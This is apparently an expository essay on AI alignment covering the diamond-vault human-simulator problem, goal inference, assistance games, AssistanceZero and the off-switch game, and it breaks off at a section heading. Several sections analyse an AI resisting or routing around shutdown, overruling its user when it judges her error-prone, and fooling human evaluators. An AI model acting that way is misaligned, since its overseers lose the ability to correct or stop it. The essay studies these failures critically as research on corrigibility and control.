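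The usual example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, a translator reports that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator reports that it is there, because a person looking at the screen would think so.

The two networks give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the developer can't use those cases to tell which one the training has produced. Where people are wrong, training for accuracy favours the human simulator. If the people labelling 1,000 cases were fooled in 30 of them, a perfect translator would match 970 of the labels and a perfect simulator would match all 1,000. Careful labelling could remove the 30 mistakes, but then both networks would match every label. The translator might still be simpler, and so easier to learn, because the simulator has to reproduce how a person reasons,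 but this becomes less likely as the AI's picture of the world grows more detailed than any person's, since the translator then has more to translate.

An answer model is a human simulator, which is not harmful in itself. The harm comes when the assistant uses the predicted answer as its goal and chooses the plan the person is most likely to say yes to. To make the answer model useful, the assistant must identify the preference that helps explain the predicted answer, which requires a way to tell the two apart inside a network.

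### Reading the model directly

The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that this may be feasible. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a network stand for. The essay claims that designers could make an AI safe if they could fully read its world model, even if they could read nothing else in the system. They would find the concept they wanted in the world model and direct the AI towards it. They could even discard the rest of the system and train a new decision-making part on top of the decoded world model.

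The essay gives two reasons to expect the concepts to be readable. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the most efficient ways of summarising the world are features of the world itself, so different learners will arrive at much the same concepts. The second is that many parts of an AI need to use its world model, so the model's contents need a consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could decode the whole model at once.

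The evidence the essay cites from existing language models is mixed. Researchers could edit single facts in a model, for example so that the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. The edited model answered questions about the tower as if it were in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Apparently the model did not store all its information about Rome in one place. The essay suggests that a unified world model may appear only in more capable systems, or that researchers had failed to recognise the one that was there. If the assistant stored facts about the woman piecemeal, a developer could correct its answer about where she wants to live, and it might still draw up her budget for the old plan.

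Even a tidy world model could contain too many concepts to choose from. The essay notes that people can be sorted by nationality, profession or political movement, and that each system is useful but none can replace the others. The woman is likewise a daughter with duties, a creature of habit, a consumer and a person with long-term plans. Each description predicts part of what she does and implies something different about what she wants. Steiner has raised this as a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, whose author expresses little confidence in the argument, replies that abstractions differ in how natural they are, and that a concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favour it. That would help an AI settle on "tree" or "person". It would help much less with the woman, because the description that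 most learning algorithms favour may not be the one that captures what matters to her.

Readers of the interpretability essay disagreed mainly about how easy it would be to find human values in a world model. One was very optimistic about finding concepts such as "chair" but very pessimistic about finding "human values", because known methods seem adequate for objects but leave values badly underdetermined. Another thought a signal for values would be easy to find, since even tiny language networks have internal features that clearly track whether a text is happy or sad. Like the first reader, the essay's author did not count on human values being a natural abstraction, and expected better results from indirect targets, such as the process by which people work out what they value, or the faithful interpretation of an instruction.

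The feature for happy and sad text shows how many questions an interpretability result can leave unanswered. To look for preferences, researchers would typically train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to predict what a user wants. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network. But the probe's training labels probably came from users' answers, so it may have found the network's prediction of the answer rather than of the preference. A developer could test this on evenings when the woman's mood and her settled wishes conflict. If the signal for "prefers the coast" jumps after every bad day at work and falls back by Saturday, it tracks the answer she is about to give. The test works only where the developer already has good reason to think her answer and her preference differ. It also doesn't show whether the assistant uses the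 signal when it plans. To find out, the developer would have to change the signal, as the researchers did with the Eiffel Tower, and see whether the plan changes.

### Searching the model for someone with a goal

A different approach is to define mathematically what it means to have a goal, and then search the world model for whatever meets the definition. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), which three participants in a research training programme wrote under Wentworth's supervision, proposes a way to do this for one person, whom they call the operator. It has five steps:

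1. Train a world model purely to predict observations.
2. Search it for processes that behave like agents, and use a classifier to recognise which of them is the operator. This gives a probability for each policy the operator might be following. The proposal calls the search tool an "Agentometer".
3. Use a second tool, the "Utiliscope", to turn these into probabilities for the operator's utility function, which gives every course of events a number for how much the operator wants it.
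4. Have the AI search for the actions whose predicted results score highest.
5. Keep training the world model, so that the estimate of the utility function improves with it.

The utility function scores states of the AI's world model, not camera images or the operator's replies. In principle, this deals with the pointers problem, because a plan that only looks good to the operator would get no extra score for looking good.

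The third step depends on a measure of intelligence, which the proposal takes from the work of Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment. It asks how hard it would be to do as well as the operator by luck:

intelligence = −log₂(chance that a random policy does at least as well)

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the operator by some utility function, the operator's intelligence by that function is 10. The proposal then favours utility functions that are short to write down and that make the operator look intelligent. In the simplest version,

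weight of a utility function = 2^(intelligence − length in bits)

Some invented figures show how this would apply to the woman.

| What she might want | Length in bits | Random policies that do as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and control over her time | 30 | 1 in 2⁴⁰ | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| The same, except for the coast after a bad day | 42 | 1 in 2⁴⁵ | 2³ = 8 |
| Nothing | 2 | all of them | 2⁻² = 0.25 |
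| Exactly what she does at each moment | 1,000,010 | 1 in 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 |
| The opposite of company and control | 31 | nearly all of them | 2⁻³¹, or almost 0 |

The intended explanation gets more than 99% of the weight, and the opposite explanation gets almost none. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that neither her behaviour nor simplicity can exclude the opposite explanation. The proposal can exclude it by assuming that she is good at getting what she wants, which is the kind of normative assumption they said an observer needs. The second row shows why its authors expect the method to cope with irrational people. An exception for bad days makes her look slightly more competent, but stating it takes more bits than it gains, so the method attributes her behaviour on those evenings to imperfect competence.

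However, a simple and frequent mistake would get through. Suppose she tends to stick with whatever she already has. Writing this into her utility function might take only 6 more bits, and it might explain so much of her behaviour that only one random policy in 2⁵⁰ would do as well. The weight is then 2^(50 − 36) = 16,384, sixteen times that of the intended explanation, and the AI would conclude that she values keeping things as they are. According to the proposal, the balance between simplicity and intelligence will need tuning, perhaps on simpler test agents. That would work if their goals were known, but the right balance for them might be wrong for her.

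The second step is even harder. According to the proposal, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the processes that a neural network's world model represents. Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, has a mathematical answer. A program counts as running if the AI's beliefs about the physical world are incompatible with that program giving a different output. Nobody has turned this into a method for neural networks, and the proposal's own formulas had been tested only on a toy problem with very few possible policies, goals and environments.

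Once it can find agents, the AI has to pick the right one. A chess program pursues a short goal with great skill, so it might score higher than any person. *Finding Goals in the World Model* mentions thermometers and evolution as other candidates. Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), narrows the search to agents that were causally responsible for the AI's existence, which leaves fewer candidates for the classifier. *Finding Goals in the World Model* omits this step and describes its version as much less rigorous than Kosoy's.

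One reader asked why this mathematics was necessary, since a tool that could find bundles of preferences in a world model could just look for the bundle that becomes active when the AI talks to the operator. That might well find the operator, but a human simulator would also become active in every conversation with her, so the designer would still have to check that the bundle contained her preferences.

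Steiner's more fundamental objection is that the woman has no say in which model of her the formula chooses. The formula selects a model by how simple it is and how competent it makes her look. If she learned that the assistant had modelled her as someone who values keeping things as they are, she might reply that this is a bad habit and that she would like help with it. The formula has no way to take that reply into account. In *Goodhart*, the final essay of the series *Reducing Goodhart*, he argues that choosing a model of people should mean learning how they want to be modelled, and that designers shouldn't derive it from "human-agnostic principles". The AI may then need two models of her, the most accurate one for predicting what she will do and another for deciding what counts as good for her.

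### A hidden fact or a chosen description

This objection raises the question of whether the woman's preference is a fact about her that the assistant can get right or wrong, like her blood type. It might instead be part of one of several good descriptions of her, in which case the assistant has to choose between them partly by asking which she would accept. The examples in the earlier sections work either way.

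Some philosophers of mind and alignment researchers doubt that facts alone can settle such questions. jbkjr (2021) argues in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* that no observer-independent fact determines whether a system is an agent. One reader replied that the same is true of every category, not just agents. But people often disagree about what somebody really wants, whereas they rarely disagree in ways that matter about whether something is a chair.

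In *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner applies this view to preferences. He argues that even complete knowledge of a person's brain would leave room for different conclusions about what the person wants. When he says that he likes dancing, he is using a model of himself in which dancing is one way to spend part of a day. When he says that he likes the taste of sugar, he is using a different model, made up of brief sensations. Neither model is the true one. An AI that combined them badly might keep him at home eating sugar for the rest of his life, and he has clear views about why that would be wrong.

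The series takes its name from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Researchers often apply the law to AI by supposing that a person has a single set of true values and that the AI learns something close to them. When the AI then searches for the best outcome, it finds cases where its version differs from the true values. The AI would therefore have to match those values almost exactly, though nobody can observe them. Steiner compares reasonable models of a person with each other, without assuming a set of true values. The danger is then that the AI will move the world into a state where those models disagree, and a designer can observe that disagreement.

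The two readings lead to different plans. Suppose the assistant has ten models of the woman, all of which predict her behaviour equally well. All ten rate an ordinary seaside plan at 8. Nine rate a very strange plan at 2, and one rates it at 1,000. If exactly one model is true and the assistant doesn't know which, the strange plan has an expected rating of (9 × 2 + 1,000)/10 = 101.8, and the assistant should choose it. If the ten are alternative descriptions of the same woman, one high rating doesn't justify overriding the nine low ones. The assistant can treat the disagreement as a sign that the plan lies outside the situations in which it makes sense to talk about her preferences.

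Steiner accepts that in easy cases we can speak as if people had true values, because every reasonable model agrees. If the assistant thought she wanted to be cold and lonely, it would be wrong. He also doesn't deny that other evidence can narrow the choice. One critic argued that knowledge of evolution tells us a lot about what people probably want, and rightly added that the difficulty of inferring values from outside doesn't show that they don't exist. But to use evolution as evidence, an observer must first decide what other evolved creatures want, which requires the same kind of interpretation.

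The weakest part of Steiner's view is that the AI has to learn how people want to be modelled from people it must already be modelling somehow. He grants that this is circular and considers it acceptable, but it makes the result depend on where the AI starts. He also lists as unsolved how an AI should find out about such wishes and change its learning in response. Another reader observed that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly if AI systems are inventing new technologies, and then the assistant can't keep to options on which all the models agree.

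The second reading is still the safer one for a designer to build on. It gives the same results as the first where the models agree. Where they disagree, it doesn't require the assistant to risk the woman's retirement on the assumption that a fact exists which nobody knows how to check. But if the fact does exist, the assistant will sometimes pass over a plan that would have been wonderful for her.

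### Whether preferences are the right thing to look for

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that both readings start from too poor a notion of what matters to people. A preference is just an ordering of two options. It can mean that someone tends to choose one, enjoys it more, or judges it better overall, but it doesn't include a reason in any of these senses. Philosophers call such a concept thin, whereas thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, both describe a thing and evaluate it.

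An assistant needs to know the reasons for a preference when the options change. Suppose it has correctly learned that the woman prefers the coast to the job, and then a cheaper house comes up in an inland town. If she wanted the coast because two of her friends live there, and they are about to move to the inland town, she should probably look at the house. If she wanted the sea, she shouldn't. The assistant can't tell from the preference alone whether to suggest the house, because the preference fits both reasons.

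Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to the usual way of representing preferences. A reward function normally scores each step separately and adds up the scores, so it can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise. Whether a move to the coast breaks a promise depends on what the woman told her mother years ago. A utility function can score whole histories, including the promise, but that freedom again allows the explanation that she wants exactly what she does.

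Both kinds of function also assume that she can always compare two options. The researchers describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equally good. The Bradley–Terry formula would record this gap as a tie, but improving one option slightly can tell the two apart. If the woman were exactly indifferent between the job and the coast, a slightly larger pension would make her choose the job. If she still can't say which she prefers, no utility function fits her. The job and the coast would need the same number, yet the job with the larger pension would need a higher number than the original job but not a higher one than the coast.

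They propose instead to model a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. The woman first judges each plan separately by what she cares about, such as company, security and her duty to her mother. She then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, which may leave some plans unranked. Finally, she chooses using whatever ranking she has. They suggest that language models could supply part of the first stage, because these models seem to learn roughly how people use words like "helpful" from the text they imitate. They don't think a language model alone would model a person well, and would build its knowledge of concepts into a more structured account of how people think.

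This is an objection to what the assistant looks for, and the reasons for modelling the woman still hold. A three-stage model is still an answer model, but it has reasons where the earlier ones had a single number. It is also harder to learn, since several sets of reasons can lead to the same choice, just as several combinations of preference and error can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to limit the possibilities by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. The assistant would then give more weight to a decision the woman had thought about for a month than to one she made in a minute, and it would not consider that she might be trying to defeat herself. This is another normative assumption, though most people would find it easier to accept than a formula about random policies.

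They also conclude more broadly that an AI should follow the standards of its role, such as a good assistant's, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. They present this as part of a research agenda and don't claim to have proved it. For the woman, the two aims overlap a good deal, because a good adviser has to find out what the client wants. The aims differ when she has no ranking to find. An assistant built to satisfy preferences would keep asking until its estimate favoured one of the plans. A good adviser would tell her what each plan offers and what she would give up by choosing it, and would not pretend that she had already chosen through her answers.

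## Acting while unsure what people want

An assistant that is 60% sure the woman wants the coast still has to decide what to do this evening. It could pay a deposit on a cottage, ask her another question or leave the matter until Saturday. Each choice has a drawback, so the assistant needs a common scale for comparing them.

### One goal and two players

The assistance game provides that scale. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a person and a robot, by which they mean any AI system. In each round, both players see the state of the world, s, and each takes an action. Both then receive the same reward,

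R(s, person's action, robot's action; θ)

and the world moves to a new state. The symbol θ stands for everything about the person that determines how good an outcome is for her. She knows θ from the start. The robot has only a prior over θ, and it learns more by watching what she does.

The robot's aim stays fixed, and only its estimate of θ changes. If a person wants coffee in the morning, a robot in an assistance game learns this and makes her some, whereas a robot that adopted her reward function as its own would want coffee for itself.

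Because the person and the robot share the reward, the person gains by teaching the robot what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of two players who make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But if the robot assumes she is acting as if alone, it will infer from two paperclips that θ is between 0.5 and 1, guess about 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, it will infer that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 in the first round but gains her 3.2 in the second.

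Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the players can do as well as possible even if the robot bases its actions only on the current state and its current probabilities for θ. A question is useful because the answer changes those probabilities, and the robot can compare the benefit of asking with that of acting.

Suppose the right plan is worth 1 to the woman and the wrong one −1. If the assistant settles on the coast tonight, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Asking her again tonight would add almost nothing. On an ordinary Saturday, she names the plan she prefers nine times in ten, so waiting and following her answer is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, minus any value lost to the delay. The assistant can compare these values to decide when to ask, so it needs no separate rule. It should wait unless the delay would reduce the value by more than 0.6, as it might if another buyer wants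 the cottage.

The definition assumes that the woman knows θ. That is reasonable for the monthly or yearly pension, but much less so for a life by the sea that she has never tried.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in the block-building computer game Minecraft. A person builds a house, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. They build in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose one for a mistake. Volunteers had built the houses used as goals, and the researchers kept some back for testing.

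The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that learns directly from the reward. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it mainly learned from the noisy reward to stop placing them. The best version built 7% of the house. They rewarded this version only for its own actions, which they warn could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting.

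AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves. That search requires knowing the result of each move, but here the result depends on the hidden plan and on what the person does next. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next action, along with good moves and the likely future reward. The network predicts the plan by giving a probability for every type of block at each position in the grid. In the same test as PPO, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200.

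The simulated person is an answer model for actions, and the researchers compared eight versions. Two chose actions to maximize reward, one with some randomness, much like the Boltzmann model. Both predicted real players badly and worked far too fast, finishing at least 96% of a house in five minutes when real people finished 42%. Three more imitated recordings of 18 sessions played by five people. These predicted single actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the one trained on all the recordings finished only 17% in five minutes. The last three combined imitation with planning. The best finished 44%, close to the human figure, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

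They compared that assistant with two others modelled on common ways of training language models. The first learned to predict what a builder would do next and acted when it was confident, like code-completion software. To make the second, they trained the first further on recordings of an expert human helper, as developers do before RLHF, and kept the best of 540 combinations of settings.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions by the simulated person |
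|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the builder | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

After a practice round, sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

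Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full RLHF system, because it is hard for a rater to say whether a single step to the left was helpful. So the study shows that an assistance game can beat imitation in a large space of goals, but not that it beats RLHF. The study also didn't involve hard questions. Unlike the woman thinking about her retirement, participants knew θ exactly, because they could see a transparent blueprint of the house, and each block was either right or wrong.

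The researchers also sketch how developers could train language models this way. Each message in a conversation would count as an action, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. It would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would still mark the task as unfinished. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the user never sees.

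This suits programming well, because tests can find a bug the user missed, but for retirement planning, the judge's verdict would become the new ground truth. The simulated user would also need to make realistic human errors. If she always knew what she wanted and said so, the assistant would learn to take answers at face value.

### The off switch

People also need to be able to stop an AI that is about to do the wrong thing. But an AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) when an AI would leave its off switch alone.

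In their game, the AI is considering one action and isn't sure how good it would be for the person. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0 to the person.

Suppose the assistant is considering the deposit on the cottage. It gives a 90% probability that paying is worth 1 to the woman and a 10% probability that paying is worth −2. Paying at once is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. If she always knows which case she is in, deferring to her is worth 0.9, because she allows the good deposit and stops the bad one. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever case she is in. Deferring is then worth

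0.9 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × e = 0.9 − 1.1e

This is more than 0.7 only if e is below about 0.18. The limit changes with the assistant's confidence.

| Probability that paying is good for her | Paying at once | Doing nothing | Deferring to her | Deferring is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 − 1.4e | 43% |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 − 1.1e | 18% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.99 − 1.01e | 2% |

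At 60%, the assistant would otherwise do nothing, so her decision only has to be better than that. At 99%, it will wait for her only if she is almost never wrong. When acting is better than doing nothing, the general rule is that deferring beats acting if

e / (1 − e) < expected loss / expected gain

where the expected gain is 0.9 and the expected loss 0.2 in the middle row.

The kind of error also matters, because the assistant gains from bypassing the woman only if it expects her to block good deposits. If her only mistake is to approve bad deposits, deferring is worth 0.9 − 0.2e, which is never less than the 0.7 that paying at once is worth. If her only mistake is to stop good ones, deferring is worth 0.9 − 0.9e, and the assistant does better by paying at once when e is above 22%.

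Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be good or bad. They also analyse a person who follows the Boltzmann model and so errs less when more is at stake. With β = 1, the woman would allow the good deposit 73% of the time and the bad one 12%, and deferring would be worth 0.63. With β = 2, deferring would be worth 0.79, which is more than acting would be worth.

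If the AI's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

advantage of deferring = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of a correction

Responsiveness is how much the person's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, for each unit increase in the action's value. A correction is any decision that goes against the AI's best guess. The second term is what the AI would lose by deferring if the switch went off at random. So the AI has a reason to defer only if the person's decisions depend on how good the action is, and that reason is stronger when the AI is less sure of the action's value.

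A designer can't just make the AI as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI with more doubt than the evidence justified was more willing to defer but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also think that not every AI should defer to everyone. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school shouldn't give the child an off switch.

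This result is awkward for anyone who wants an AI to model human error, because the information that lets an assistant correct for a person's mistakes also gives it a reason to overrule that person. The assistant gets e from its answer model. Suppose it is 90% sure about the deposit and believes the woman gets 30% of such decisions wrong after a bad day. Deferring is then worth 0.57, and the assistant does better by paying without asking her. An assistant with a trusted human channel never makes this calculation, because it can't conclude that she is too unreliable to obey.

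### When disobedience helps

Overruling a person is sometimes the right thing to do. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared two robots that receive an order at every step. One always obeys, while the other infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever fits them best. If the second robot starts with a correct model of the person, its expected reward is never lower than the obedient robot's on any step. It becomes fully obedient only if the person is perfectly rational. The more errors the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it learns more slowly because the orders are noisier.

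These results assume that the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the model omits something the person cares about. Suppose the woman is choosing between three villages, and the assistant knows only how large the houses are and how good the transport is. The first village scores −1 on both, the second 0 and the third 1. No matter how the assistant weighs size against transport, the second village can never be the single best choice. If she picks it because her sister lives there, the assistant will always treat her choice as a mistake.

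In the simulations, a robot that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. For the same reason, they prefer a simpler estimation method that ignores the prior and picks the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. A robot using this method follows a person's first order whenever some set of preferences could explain it. It also chooses the same actions even if it has the wrong value for how noisy the person's orders are.

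They use this property to check the model. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, but for each one it also works out what it would have done if it had seen only that order. If its list of features is adequate, these choices should nearly always match the person's orders. If they often differ, the list is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This check improved the robot's results when features were missing and worsened them only slightly when none were. The assistant could use the same check to learn that something other than size and transport matters to her, even if it never found out about the sister.

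### A sign error

In an assistance game, the AI treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether this is desirable or a flaw, citing Milli and colleagues for the first view and Ryan Carey for the second. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives a small example of how this approach to shutdown can fail.

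The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The AI has the correct formula in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The misprogrammed AI is still unsure about θ, as the theory recommends, but it expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the person tells it about θ can make it choose the safe action.

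In 5% of cases, the formula is wrong and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so people would do better not to run the AI. An off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the faulty AI expects to gain by continuing.

Carey then considers an AI hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one instead. A working AI then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

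Even this protection fails if the faulty AI can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can press the button. Programmers could give it a large reward for shutting down, but then a working AI would also shut itself down and achieve nothing. Or they could give it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing from the point where the button is available. Small differences in expected reward would then decide its behaviour. The AI lets people stop it if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but takes the route without a working button if it could gain slightly by using the button's parts for something else.

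Carey mainly argues that people most need an off switch when everything else has gone wrong, but the theorems about deference assume that the AI's prior and reward formula are correct. A check like Milli and colleagues' can catch some errors, but the AI could still resist shutdown because of the errors it misses. Carey would rather rely on a small, verified piece of shutdown code than on getting an entire model of human values right. However, his example shows only that failure is possible, because he chose the −50 and the 10% himself.

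### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty about what people want doesn't reliably make an AI defer to them, even if its code has no errors. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it using the example of an AI that makes office supplies and has to guess which kind people want.

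A simple example shows why one might expect an uncertain AI to defer to people. An AI has started making blue paperclips when its programmer shouts and reaches for the off switch. The AI rules out blue paperclips, which leaves two theories of what it should make, red paperclips or yellow staples. It considers them equally likely, and the wrong product would be worth nothing. If it guesses, it can expect half of the possible value. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want, which will also achieve some fraction q of what the AI is aiming for. It should therefore allow the shutdown if q is above a half. If a million equally likely theories remained instead of two, a guess would be worth almost nothing, so even a tiny q would be enough reason to defer.

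Yudkowsky adds that the AI can instead refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. This gives it the full value minus whatever it loses by finding out, which is more than q unless q is close to 1. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already pointed to the same gap in the off-switch game, where the person's decision is the AI's only source of information. They wrote that with other sources, the AI might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide.

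The value of q is below 1 because the AI's way of learning doesn't lead it to what people want. In the example, it will end up making some kind of stationery whatever they say. The planning assistant could have a less obvious fault. Suppose its designers gave it a fixed answer model that treats everything the woman says about her friends as politeness. After reading ten years of her messages, it becomes confident that she wants to live alone. She sees the plan and types "stop". The assistant had put the probability that she would object at 95%, whether or not the plan was good for her, so her objection doesn't lower its confidence.

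Designers can't avoid this by making the AI believe it can learn nothing about θ from people's behaviour. That would remove its reason to keep learning from them, but also its reason to defer to them.

If the assistant correctly learned what a person wants, its loss of deference would matter much less, because it would still stop whenever she had good reason to want it to. The objection therefore applies to anyone who hopes that uncertainty will make up for a wrong method of learning. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes it harder to avoid relying on that hope, because no amount of observed behaviour can show that the method is right.

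### Whether some doubt can always remain

Stuart Russell, who worked on assistance games and the off-switch game, replied to Yudkowsky in the same 2022 exchange that it was unfair to say learning people's preferences only moves the problem up a level. He argued that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing a correct method for finding square roots is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but said this doesn't help people switch off an AI that has the wrong rule.

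Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether anyone could train a modern AI to play an assistance game. Russell pointed out that AlphaZero contains an old-fashioned search program. Yudkowsky accepted this but said that such systems can pursue only goals defined by their sensory data or within an environment that the programmers know completely. AssistanceZero, a system descended from AlphaZero, has since played a large assistance game in Minecraft, but Minecraft is an environment that the programmers know completely.

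Russell maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. He described an AI that starts with a weak prior and converges gradually as it learns. His reply works only if the AI never becomes fully certain, so that it can always learn something from a person's decision to switch it off.

The off-switch formula shows how uncertain the AI must be before it will defer to a person. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, and the action is worth either 1 or −2. The AI will defer only if it gives the bad outcome a probability of at least 2.6%. Below that, it will act without asking, even though it is still somewhat uncertain. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000, a probability of about 1 in 19,000 is enough to make it defer. Russell's reply is therefore much more convincing for actions that could be disastrous, provided the AI recognises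 that they could be and the person is still right 95% of the time.

The AI must also be unsure about the right things. Carey's faulty AI was uncertain about θ but not about the plus sign. He argues that a safe AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no computer could do the full calculation. Adding features, as Milli and colleagues recommend, is a practical step in that direction, but designers can add only the features they think of.

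*Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. One is that the person never asks for a shutdown when it isn't needed. The woman would break this condition if she stopped a good plan on a bad evening. Another is that the AI knows everything the person has observed. This would fail if her sister had told her on the phone that the village floods every winter and the AI didn't know about the call.

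Russell's reply answers the objection when the AI still considers the truth plausible and its model of human answers treats "stop" as informative, but not when the model is wrong in a way the AI can't represent. An off switch has to work in that case too. Keeping the AI uncertain is still worthwhile because it makes the AI ask more and act less rashly, but designers shouldn't rely on uncertainty as the AI's only reason to stop.

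### Obeying without agreeing

A designer can let the assistant model almost everything the woman says but make it obey "stop" whatever it thinks of her reasons, which makes that one instruction a trusted human channel. In the example where she gets 30% of decisions wrong, obeying her is worth 0.57 and paying at once is worth 0.7, so the rule loses 0.13 on average. But the assistant calculates that loss from its own model, and if the model is wrong, the rule may save her a great deal.

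Making the rule hold is difficult, as Carey's example of the route around the button shows. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of problems, no AI that maximizes a single stream of reward can satisfy all five standard requirements for accepting correction. It proposes several separate rewards in a strict order of priority, with safety ranked above the task so that no gain on the task could outweigh a loss of safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. It also requires the AI to work effectively when it isn't stopped, and neither to block the stop nor to trigger it.

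*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a robot guide dog that should refuse its blind owner's order to cross on a green light if a car is about to run the light. But the proposal also calls for a chain of command that lets the user override the robot's objection. Similarly, the assistant could tell the woman that she has had a bad day and might see things differently on Saturday, then leave the deposit unpaid if she still says no. She would keep the final decision, though a very persuasive assistant could still change her mind.

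## When the AI can change the answers or the preferences

An assistant that talks to the woman every day will influence her, whether or not anyone intends it to. It can change her answers without changing what she wants, which makes the answers inaccurate. For example, it might mention the coast only after bad days at work, or leave the winter floods out of its summary. It can also change what she wants. A year of articles about happy people in seaside villages might make her long for the sea, and her answers would then be accurate about a preference she didn't have before.

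The errors discussed earlier, such as those from tiredness or confusing wording, arise even if the AI puts no pressure on anyone. An AI that gains from such errors has a reason to cause more of them.

### What an AI gains by changing the answers

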